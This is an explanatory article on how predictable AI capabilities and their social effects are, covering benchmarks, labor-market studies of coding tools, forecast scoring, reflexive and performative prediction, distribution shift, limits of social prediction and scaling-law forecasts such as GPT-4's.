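# How Predictable Are AI Capabilities and Their Effects on Society?

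## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is checked

Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting means predicting what AI systems will be able to do, how they will behave once people use them, and how they will change society. Governments and companies rely on these predictions when they write rules, plan hiring or decide how much to invest. The practice is about as old as the field. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) traces it to the Dartmouth conference of the 1950s, whose attendees answered a poll on future progress. Forecasters today use two broad kinds of methods. Statistical methods extend a measured series, such as test scores or computing power, into the future. Judgmental methods collect people's opinions through surveys, prediction markets or forecasting tournaments.

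In 1995, in the first edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Most other early forecasts did badly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest this was because forecasters usually tried to predict "machine intelligence" in general, which nobody had a way to measure, while chess had an accepted rating scale.

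### Capability, behavior and impact

A capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do, usually as a score on a defined test by a given date. The test is often a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare systems. Some forecasters prefer to predict a time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person.

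A behavior forecast is a prediction of how often a released system will do a given thing in real use, such as how often a chatbot will give advice that breaks its developer's safety policy. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes that developers state expected rates of misbehavior before release and compare them with the rates users encounter.

An impact forecast is a prediction of an effect on people or institutions, such as employment, revenue or learning.

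Forecasts about AI can seem to conflict when they are about different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, distinguishes when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, from when it is used in widespread products and when it measurably changes productivity, labor markets or security. Computer scientists mostly forecast when a capability will exist, and economists mostly forecast when it will change the economy. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right.

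Nobody knows in advance how long the gap will be. US manufacturing took two to four decades to show sector-wide productivity gains from electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that past gaps will hold for AI. But fast sign-ups are weak evidence against a long gap, because signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller change than reorganizing a factory.

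### From a coding model to a hiring decision

Software development shows how uncertainty accumulates between a capability and its effect on society. A forecaster could predict a model's score on SWE-bench exactly and still be unsure how the model would affect software development. The benchmark uses problems that users reported in real software projects, and counts a problem as solved when the model's change passes a set of hidden tests. It doesn't include the colleagues, deadlines and customers that developers deal with at work.

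*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of engineers' work at 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them late or not at all. Coding agents, which carry out longer tasks semi-autonomously, raised the number of lines of code by 30%. The estimated effect on completed work items was small and statistically insignificant, and the data rule out an increase above 12%. The extra code was held up at review, where colleagues check changes before release. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often sent the code back for revision. A forecaster who correctly predicted both the agents' capabilities and the gain in coding speed would still have overestimated the gain to the firm by assuming that completed work would rise as much.

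Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied how GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, affected hiring at 5,414 multinational firms. Early adopters were already hiring more than other firms before Copilot existed, so a direct comparison would be misleading. Raymond and Dillon instead used the dates of routine contract reviews with GitHub, which firms had set before Copilot's launch and which made adoption easier. Among firms that adopted because of such a review, quarterly technical hiring fell by 29% after a year, from roughly 55 hires to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced ones did not change.

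Even the direction of that result was hard to foresee. Earlier experiments had found that novices gain the most from AI on individual tasks, so a forecaster could reasonably have expected firms to want more of them. Whether the prediction "AI will reduce programming jobs" counts as correct also depends on whether it means new hires or people employed. Raymond and Dillon found no change in separations or in total technical headcount over the first year, because the missing hires amount to less than 0.2% of a firm's workforce per quarter. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment either. Neither study shows what happens in the whole economy, where rejected applicants may find work at smaller employers and adopting firms may take business from competitors.

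A forecaster can be fairly sure of each step in a forecast and still be unsure that all of them will happen. If a forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 to the model reaching its score on time, 0.8 to wide use in firms if it does, and 0.8 to a fall in junior hiring if firms use it widely, the chance that all three happen is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Hiring can also fall for unrelated reasons. Among firms in the Copilot study that never adopted the tool, the monthly hiring rate dropped from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024, so a forecast of "less hiring because of AI" could have looked right even if AI had no effect on hiring.

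*Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem* (Lee, 2026) describes the general difficulties of forecasting AI's effects on work: capability does not imply adoption, firms adopt AI where they expect it to help most, and effects differ between workers and workplaces. Lee recommends forecasting intermediate steps, such as adoption and changes in workflow, as separate targets. The outcomes of these steps can be observed sooner than effects on the labor market, and forecasters can use them to find where a long-range forecast went wrong.

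### What makes a deployment environment open

An open deployment environment is a real-world setting where users, tasks, connected tools, incentives and rules vary and change in ways the developer does not control. A coding assistant sold to thousands of firms works in this kind of environment. A chess program in a tournament works in a closed one, because the board and rules are fixed.

Users differ from the start, and their behavior also changes. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), people adapt to a system's outputs after release, and unintended uses appear. A programmer who finds that an assistant writes good tests will give it more tests to write, then perhaps whole features, so the mix of tasks shifts from the one the developer examined. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) points out that organizations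 have limited time and money for testing, so their evaluations cover only some of what a system will eventually face.

A deployment may also gain new tools or responsibilities after its first evaluation, which leaves the earlier findings incomplete, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes. A product may change while keeping its name. Copilot, for example, first ran on OpenAI's Codex model and later on several others. Large companies block software that their legal and security staff have not approved, and open-source projects have begun to write policies on whether contributors may use AI and whether they must disclose it. Such rules can change how often people use a system, and for what, even if the system stays the same.

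How an AI system performs can depend heavily on where it is used. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) examined pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code, that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Differences between projects accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long the pull requests took to resolve, even after controlling for the agent, the change and the visible attributes of the project. The data are observational and do not identify the cause of these differences. Whatever the cause, a forecast based only on tests of the agent would miss this part of the variation.

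The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for benchmark results' failure to predict how useful or risky an AI system is in practice. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that benchmarks can overestimate and underestimate progress at the same time, so a forecaster cannot correct a benchmark score by subtracting a standard percentage.

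### Predictability as a measurable property

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines AI predictability as the extent to which someone can anticipate the key "validity indicators" of present and future AI ecosystems. A validity indicator is a measurable outcome such as correctness, safety or hours saved. An ecosystem consists of AI systems, their users and the tasks they work on. The definition covers everything from a single query by one user to one system to the capabilities and safety problems of the entire field several years ahead. In an example between these extremes, a software company wants to know how many working hours a new AI assistant will save over the next six months, given the tasks, the assistant and the programmers.

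Predictability is different from performance. The paper describes six hypothetical self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5%. One system's results depend on how winding the road is and another's on fog, so a single variable is enough to predict which of their trips will go well. Two others require both variables, and the last two show no simple pattern. A passenger would be better off with a car whose failures are foreseeable, because they could stay home when it is likely to fail. But a system that always fails is perfectly predictable and useless, so the paper recommends balancing predictability and performance.

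The formal version measures unpredictability as the lowest expected error that any available predictor can achieve:

Q = min over p̂ in F of E[S(p̂, v)]

Here v is the outcome, p̂ is a predictor's probability for it, S is a rule that scores the probability against the outcome, and F is the family of predictors that a given amount of data, computing power and time allows. Predictability therefore depends on who is predicting and with what resources. An outcome that looks random to a forecaster with one variable may become clear with a second. The claim that "AI is unpredictable" is incomplete unless the speaker specifies which outcome, how far ahead and for whom.

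### Resolving and scoring a forecast

Resolution means settling a forecasting question by a rule fixed in advance. "Firms in this dataset will hire at least 10% fewer junior software engineers in 2027 than in 2026" can be resolved, while "AI will transform programming" is too vague. Statistical agencies repeatedly revise their figures on employment and wages, as Lee observes, so a good rule for an economic question names the release that will count. Prediction platforms that ask about human-level AI have to replace the broad idea with specific criteria, and Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the forecast dates earlier, since a narrow target is easier to reach.

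The usual measure for forecasts stated as probabilities is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 stands for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. For example, it could be used to score a forecaster who gives probabilities that a new coding model will pass a given benchmark score, that half of large firms will buy it within a year, and that junior hiring at those firms will fall by a tenth.

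| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 0.9 | yes (1) | 0.01 |
| Purchase by firms | 0.6 | no (0) | 0.36 |
| Junior hiring | 0.2 | no (0) | 0.04 |
| Mean (Brier score) | | | 0.137 |

A score of 0.137 means little without a baseline, a simple forecast that a better method must beat. Always forecasting 0.5 requires no knowledge and scores 0.25 whatever happens. The skill score is the fraction by which a forecast improves on the baseline's score, here 1 − 0.137/0.25, or about 0.45. A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, one that only matches the baseline has 0, and a worse one has a negative score.

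A stricter baseline lowers the forecaster's skill score. If past experience suggested that events of this sort happen three times in ten, forecasting 0.3 every time would earn a Brier score of 0.223, and the forecaster's skill would fall to about 0.39. For a series of test scores or employment figures, the natural baselines are "no change" and "the trend continues", and the size of the error replaces the Brier score. Three questions are also far too few to measure skill reliably. If half of large firms had bought the model, the same three forecasts would have earned a Brier score of 0.07 and a skill of 0.72 against the original baseline.

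Even an ideal forecaster has some error. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of an event whose true probability is 0.7, where a forecaster who always states 0.7 still averages a Brier score of 0.21. A poor score can come from poor forecasting or from randomness in the events, and comparing it with the baseline's score on the same questions helps to tell which.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. Calibration is necessary, but a forecast can be calibrated without being useful. If project maintainers reject one in five AI-written changes, a forecaster who gives every change a 20% chance of rejection is well calibrated but cannot say which ones to fix. A forecaster who is well calibrated on short, well-specified questions also may not be on long,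 vague ones. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody has a track record of predicting when human-level AI will arrive, because it has not yet arrived by any agreed definition.

Checks also differ in when they take place. In a back-test, an analyst hides the later part of a record, forecasts it from the earlier part and compares the forecast with what happened. Back-tests are quick, and an analyst can repeat them for many starting dates, but the outcome is already available and can influence the forecast. For example, someone who tries twenty curves on benchmark scores up to 2024 and reports the one that best matches 2025 has used the 2025 scores to make the forecast. Publishing a live forecast before the outcome exists prevents this, but checking it takes longer, and for questions about employment it can take years.

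### A three-part test

A forecast does more than explain the past if the forecaster fixed it before the outcome, it beats a baseline rule on the same questions, and it still beats that rule after circumstances change.

Russell and Norvig's chess forecast clearly meets the first condition. On the second, it was more accurate than a forecast of no change, but it could not beat a forecast that the trend would continue, because it was made by extending the trend. Whether it meets the third is still unknown, since one success on a steady trend doesn't show how the method would perform when the trend changes.

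That last condition is the hardest to meet in an open environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives the example of a medical AI developed mainly on data from young patients and then considered for use with older ones. Its past decisions may not rule out any particular decision in the new group. A forecast can also change conditions itself if firms or governments act on it. Lee recommends scoring forecasts repeatedly, over several time horizons, and separately checking their accuracy after major shocks or jumps in capability.

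The software firms are a small example of such a jump. Before agents arrived, the firms used assistants that suggest code as the programmer types. Chen and Stratton estimate that these assistants raised lines of code by 12%, though the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A forecast that agents would also raise lines of code by 12% would have missed most of the 30% increase that followed. A forecast of no detectable change in the firms' finished output would have been correct for both assistants and agents.

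## Theoretical limits on forecasting in open environments

Russell and Norvig's chess forecast was easy to make because the rules of chess stayed the same and a program's rating did not depend on people's expectations. Most AI forecasts have neither advantage. Researchers make discoveries that nobody foresaw, people change their plans when they hear a forecast, governments change the rules, and users give AI systems tasks that no test covered. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have studied these problems, mostly before modern AI existed, and disagree about whether the problems make forecasting impossible or only harder.

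### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the future course of history by scientific methods. He was attacking theories such as Marxism, which on his reading claim to have found laws of historical development. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict what people will discover, because knowing a discovery in advance would mean having already made it. In AI, for example, a forecaster who could fully describe next year's best training method would already have the method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he also held that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results.

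Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's key premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has now, then nobody has it now. That doesn't show how much of it there will be, or stop anyone from predicting part of what people will later accept as true. The article also mentions a milder objection, that people can foresee a discovery in outline. At the beginning of the twentieth century, for example, some people predicted television without knowing how to make a set. The article still accepts, based on past experience, that unforeseen discoveries will probably affect history. *Predictability and the growth of knowledge* (Lagerspetz, 2004) defends Popper against some of his critics but concludes that his argument rests on a weak form of historicism.

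Popper's argument is narrower than his conclusion suggests. In a passage quoted in naimisha_forest's blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper limits the argument to developments that the growth of knowledge may influence. He adds that economists can still test theories by predicting what will happen under certain conditions.

The argument doesn't rule out forecasting a rate of progress. Russell and Norvig did so for chess without knowing how engineers would improve the programs. Popper had a separate objection to such forecasts, which is that a trend, unlike a law, can stop or reverse when the conditions that produced it change. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, but society is neither. On this view, a forecaster who extrapolates benchmark scores also needs to explain why the scores rise and give a reason to think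 the causes will continue.

The rate of progress is easier to predict when it depends on many small, independent discoveries than when it depends on one large one. Suppose that 100 independent improvements each have an even chance of adding 0 or 2 points to a score. The expected gain is 100 points, with a standard deviation of 10. If a single breakthrough has an even chance of adding 0 or 200 points, the expected gain is the same but the standard deviation is 100. A forecaster can give a useful forecast in the first case without knowing what any of the discoveries will be. This requires the improvements to be independent. If they all rely on the same research budget, a cut to it could stop most of them at once.

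### Forecasts that change the outcome

A reflexive forecast changes the outcome it describes once someone publishes it or acts on it. Suppose an agency forecasts the chance that AI agents will cause a serious outage at a bank this year. Without a public warning the chance is 0.6, but banks tighten their controls when they hear a warning, and every 0.1 of published probability lowers the true chance by 0.05. If p is the published probability, the true probability is

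R(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p

If the agency publishes 0.6, the true chance falls to 0.3, so the forecast is wrong. If it publishes 0.4, the true chance is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the forecast is correct even though the banks have reacted to it.

*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) showed that a self-consistent forecast exists whenever the reaction to the forecast is continuous and bounded. When the forecast is a single probability p, R(p) is the probability of the event after p is published. R(0) can't be below 0 and R(1) can't be above 1, so R(p) − p is zero or positive at p = 0 and zero or negative at p = 1. Since R is continuous, R(p) must equal p for some p from 0 to 1. The paper used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this result to forecasts of several quantities at once. It concluded that predicting social events in public is difficult mainly for the same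 reasons as predicting them in private.

The continuity condition can fail. Suppose a regulator will ban AI agents from payment systems if the agency's published chance of the forecast event reaches 0.5, and that the true chance is 0.8 without the ban and 0.1 with it. Any forecast below 0.5 is too low because the ban doesn't happen, and any forecast of 0.5 or more is too high because it triggers the ban. The agency therefore cannot publish a single correct forecast, but it can publish the chance with the ban and the chance without it.

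Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, makes the more practical objection that the forecaster has to know R, including how much people will believe the announcement, to find the correct forecast. If banks react only half as strongly as the agency assumes, R(p) becomes 0.6 − 0.25p and the correct forecast moves from 0.4 to 0.48. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a more realistic model of a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

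In Palacio-Vera's model, people revise their expectations after each error. They can be "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be crowded, or "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people will believe it. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes a public forecast, it can come true even when no correct private forecast exists.

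People's reactions to a forecast about AI could plausibly make it less accurate or more accurate. Students may avoid an occupation that they expect everyone else to enter, while a firm may choose the coding tool it expects other firms to choose, because staff who know it will be easier to hire. Forecasts of wide and narrow adoption of the tool could therefore each come true if firms believed them. An accurate adoption forecast would then be weak evidence that the forecaster understood the market.

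### Models that retrain on their own effects

Machine-learning systems face the same problem when people act on their predictions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write θ for the settings of a predictive model and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on its predictions. The "performative risk" is the model's expected error on the data it brings about:

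PR(θ) = E over Z ~ D(θ) of ℓ(Z; θ)

Here Z is a case with its outcome, and ℓ is the loss, a measure of error such as the squared gap between prediction and outcome. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower PR. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this model produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. The two can differ, as in the outage warning example.

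| Published chance | True chance after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.300 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.240 |
| 0.425 | 0.3875 | 0.239 |

The stable forecast is 0.4, because publishing it makes the event's probability 0.4. The optimal forecast, which gives the lowest expected Brier score, is 0.425. It slightly exaggerates the danger, which makes banks a little more careful and moves the event's probability further below one-half, where the event is easier to predict. A forecaster who aims only for a low Brier score therefore has a reason to publish an inaccurate forecast.

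The difference is tiny here, but it grows with the forecast's influence. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the chance that a coin lands heads depends partly on an observable feature, with strength μ, and partly on the model's own prediction, with strength ε. The stable model gives the feature a weight of μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal model gives it a weight of μ/(1 − 2ε). If both strengths are 0.2, the weights are 0.25 and 0.33.

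Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining, and the outage example shows when this works. An agency that publishes 0.6 observes a true chance of 0.3 and publishes that next. The chance then rises to 0.45, and later forecasts of 0.45, 0.375 and 0.4125 approach 0.4, with the gap halving each time. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

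In this condition, ε is the most the data distribution can move per unit of change in the model. γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β is an upper bound on how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For squared error on a single number, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. In the outage example, ε is 0.5.

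Without the condition, retraining may never converge. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that is 0 when the forecast is at least one-half and 1 when it is lower. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 indefinitely, and no stable point exists.

Convergence doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together when the model has little influence on its data and the loss is well behaved. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, which meets the convergence condition, and methods for finding a stable point still converge to the model with the highest performative risk.

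The theory also assumes that D(θ) stays fixed, so releasing the same model at two different times must produce the same data. That is a strong assumption for an open environment, where much changes for reasons unrelated to the model. Some later methods don't require knowing the distribution exactly. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes one that trains against a set of possible distributions around a reference distribution. But a developer has to choose that set, and a new tool or group of users could produce a distribution outside it.

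### Changes of policy

*Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (Lucas, 1976) argues that a relation estimated under one policy can fail under another, because people take the policy into account when they decide what to do. The standard example is the relation between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that unemployment is 5% when inflation matches people's expectations, and falls by half a point for every point of unexpected inflation. If people expect 2% inflation, years with 4% inflation will have 4% unemployment. A government that studied these years might raise inflation permanently to 6%, expecting 3% unemployment. But once workers and firms expect 6% inflation, none of it is unexpected, and unemployment returns to 5%.

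Something similar could happen with AI benchmarks. If models with higher coding scores have so far been more useful to programmers, a government might buy only models above a certain score. Developers would then have a stronger reason to train for the test, and scores could rise without the models becoming more useful. Raymond and Dillon's estimate of Copilot's effect on hiring also depends on how firms responded to the wages, taxes and rules of a particular period, so a subsidy for training junior engineers could change the result even if Copilot stayed the same.

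Lucas's critique is mainly about forecasting the effects of new policies, and he accepted that the economic models of his time could forecast well over short periods. Economists have responded by trying to model what a policy leaves unchanged, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and using that to work out how people would behave under the new rules. In the inflation example, this means modelling how people form expectations. The approach works only if economists model these underlying factors correctly and the factors stay stable. Economists have to check both against data, some of which can come from past policy changes.

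Sarma and colleagues recommend that AI forecasters ask conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic choices. They point out that a decision-maker who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a given action would change that chance. But conditional forecasts are harder to score. If a forecaster predicts junior hiring both with and without a subsidy, only one of the predictions can be checked, because the government will either introduce the subsidy or not.

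### What a test sample guarantees

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which someone tested a system or forecast and the cases it later meets. Without such a shift, statistics gives a strong guarantee. If a developer draws n cases independently and at random from real use, the chance that the observed failure rate differs from the true one by more than t is at most

2 exp(−2nt²)

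Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an observed rate is likely to be from the true rate, and it holds for any system, however complicated. With 1,000 cases, the two rates are within 4.3 percentage points of each other with at least 95% probability.

A statistical guarantee based on a sample covers only the mix of cases the sample came from. Suppose a coding agent fails on 2% of familiar tasks. After a new tool becomes available, one-fifth of the agent's tasks are of a kind nobody has tested. If the agent succeeds on all the new tasks, its overall failure rate is 1.6%. If it fails on all of them, the rate is 21.6%. Testing another million familiar tasks would not narrow this range. Knowing that only 5% of tasks will be new would narrow it to between 1.9% and 6.9%.

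A change in the proportions of different tasks is easier to account for. If an AI agent fails on 2% of short tasks and 30% of long ones, and nine-tenths of its test tasks are short, its overall failure rate in testing is 4.8%. A developer who expects equal numbers of short and long tasks can recalculate the rate as 16%. This is valid only if the failure rate within each group stays the same, and users who give the agent more long tasks may also give it harder ones. Researchers who apply a trial result to a new population must make a similar assumption.

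General-purpose AI makes forecasting harder because, as *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out, there is no single task or distribution on which to verify it. If a system's failures follow a pattern that testers have seen, developers can still keep it away from cases where it is likely to fail. But the method that predicts failures also learns from past cases, so it too may be wrong about unfamiliar ones. A cautious developer could reject every unfamiliar case, but this would make the system less useful.

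### Measured ceilings on social prediction

These arguments don't show how large forecasting errors will be in practice. Researchers have tried to measure these errors in social settings with unusually good data. They usually report R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model's predictions account for. It works like the skill score, with the average outcome as the baseline.

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition in which 160 teams used data on children's lives from birth to age nine to predict six outcomes at age 15. The data came from a long-running study of 4,242 American families and included almost 13,000 variables. The outcomes were the child's school grades and "grit" (perseverance), the household's material hardship and whether it was evicted, and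 whether the main caregiver lost a job or took part in job training. The organizers withheld some families' outcomes until the end to test the predictions out of sample.

The best R² was about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The best entries were only somewhat more accurate than the organizers' simple regression on four variables chosen by an expert. The errors depended much more on the family than on the method, so better algorithms alone would probably not have helped much. These lives might still be predictable with other data, because a few thousand families is a small sample for modern machine learning and surveys miss many events that matter to a family.

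In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how many times people would share a link on Twitter. They used 852 million tweets by 51 million users, so lack of data is a less likely explanation for their results. They trained their models on the first three weeks of February 2015 and tested them on the last week. Features of the content gave an R² below 0.05, and basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, gave nearly 0.2. Adding the average number of retweets the user had received in the past raised it to 0.42. In a smaller set of tweets with complete information, the best model reached 0.48. Past success alone predicted sharing almost as well as all the features together.

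Martin and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the remaining variation is random, although they accept that better features might appear. This seems possible, because the study judged a tweet's topic from the title of the linked page, which is a crude way to tell whether people will find the content funny or important.

Martin and colleagues simulated the spread of "products" through a network of 7 million users to separate the effects of chance from those of missing information. They ran 8 billion cascades, each a chain of sharing that starts from one user. They knew each product's exact appeal and which user first shared it, so any remaining error came from chance in the spread. With identical products and settings that matched Twitter, the highest possible R² was 0.93. When appeal varied by 15% between products, it fell to 0.60, probably because more contagious products have larger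 and more variable cascades. Errors in estimating appeal lowered the limit further. In one setting, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the error rose from 20% to 30%. These limits come from a simplified model of contagion, and a more realistic one could give different numbers.

Forecasters do better if they can observe early growth before making a prediction. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014) observes a cascade until it reaches a certain size and then predicts its further growth, with strong results. Martin and colleagues reply that this method relies on early success leading to later success, so it can't predict in advance what will succeed. The method would still help an AI developer forecast a product's adoption from its first month of sales, but a regulator who has to decide before release would not have that data.

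The choice of question can also make the same system look predictable or unpredictable. Fewer than 3% of the cascades in the Twitter data involved ten or more retweets, so someone who always predicted fewer than ten would be right more than 97% of the time. *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (Hofman, Sharma and Watts, 2017) argues that researchers should agree on standard tasks and measures to make such results comparable. It also argues that social scientists have focused too much on explaining past data and should check whether their explanations predict new outcomes.

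A model can be accurate on average and still predict individual cases badly. In an earlier Twitter study that Martin and colleagues cite, predicted and actual cascade sizes agreed almost perfectly on average, with an R² of 0.98, but the model explained only about a third of the variation between individual cascades. Chen and Stratton's estimate for coding agents is also an average, and may be a poor guide to any one firm. Forecasts for a whole industry can be more accurate because independent errors partly cancel out, but errors caused by a recession or a new regulation don't, because they affect many firms at once.

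### Limits that better data can reduce

Better data would reduce the part of the error in the Twitter study that comes from poor measures of appeal. But even in principle, a forecaster cannot use data to remove the part that comes from chance, to learn the content of a discovery that nobody has made, or to make a correct single forecast when people's reactions to forecasts jump in a way that makes every such forecast wrong.

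Other limits come from missing information and can shrink as that information becomes available. An agency that publishes many forecasts can learn how people react to them, and economists who have observed several policies can estimate the effects of a new one more confidently. Developers can test systems on new kinds of tasks once they have examples.

Data on an AI system's failure rate can go out of date before a developer has collected enough of it. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 random cases are enough to estimate a failure rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. A team that can check 1,000 cases a month would take about a year and a half to check that many, and by then its users may have different tools and tasks.

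## Predicting test scores from training compute

Training a large language model is closer to a closed environment than using one is, because the developer chooses the data, the size of the model and the amount of computing power ("compute"). Some of the most accurate forecasts in AI predict a result of training called pretraining loss, which measures how well the model predicts text. It is much harder to predict what the model can do from its loss.

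### Pretraining loss and scaling laws

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. To compute the loss, developers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). A model that always gives the right token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data and GPT-4 about 0.91, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the right token.

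Losses are only comparable if the models predict the same text, divided into tokens in the same way. If a text is 100 tokens for one model and 125 for another, the second will have a 20% lower loss per token even if both predict the whole text equally well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises this problem for comparisons between developers.

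*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls as a power law when model size, data or compute grows. For compute, the exponent was about −0.05, so ten times as much compute reduces the loss by about 11%. The paper advised developers to use most of any additional compute to train larger models.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) revised that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Their formula for the loss is

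L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, because text can't be predicted perfectly.

The largest models used to fit the formula had about 16 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to plan a much larger model, Chinchilla, to be trained with roughly the same compute as an existing model, Gopher.

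| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla did turn out better, scoring 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60%. But nobody could have predicted a 7.5-point gain from a 0.06 difference in loss without data on how loss relates to MMLU scores. The formula's constants are also less certain than they look. *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from the original charts and found that the published formula fitted them poorly.

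### The GPT-4 predictions

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasts that the company made before it knew the results. For the loss, it used

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute, c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and a and b are constants. OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained by the same methods as GPT-4 with at most 1/10,000 of its compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training started, and without using any partial results, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. The prediction was very close to the actual loss.

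Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI also registered predictions of how often the model would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks. The company extrapolated from models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, assuming that the average logarithm of the pass rate would follow a power law. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

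The method works only for problems that the smaller models can sometimes solve. When a model fails every attempt, its pass rate is too low to estimate, so OpenAI restricted the analysis to problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts. This restriction excludes cases where an entirely new ability would appear.

Another task, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model can judge if a bet was worth taking when the bet's result is misleading. Larger models had been doing worse on it, but GPT-4 did much better, so a forecaster who extended the trend would have got the direction of change wrong.

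The loss forecast is still one of the strongest results in AI forecasting, because OpenAI fixed it in advance and extrapolated over a factor of 10,000 in compute. OpenAI also controlled the training conditions, which outside forecasters rarely do. It didn't publish GPT-4's size, data or compute, so nobody outside the company can repeat the forecast. Sarma and colleagues count scaling laws among the inputs with predictive value, but they also find that influential AI forecasting models lack independent validation.

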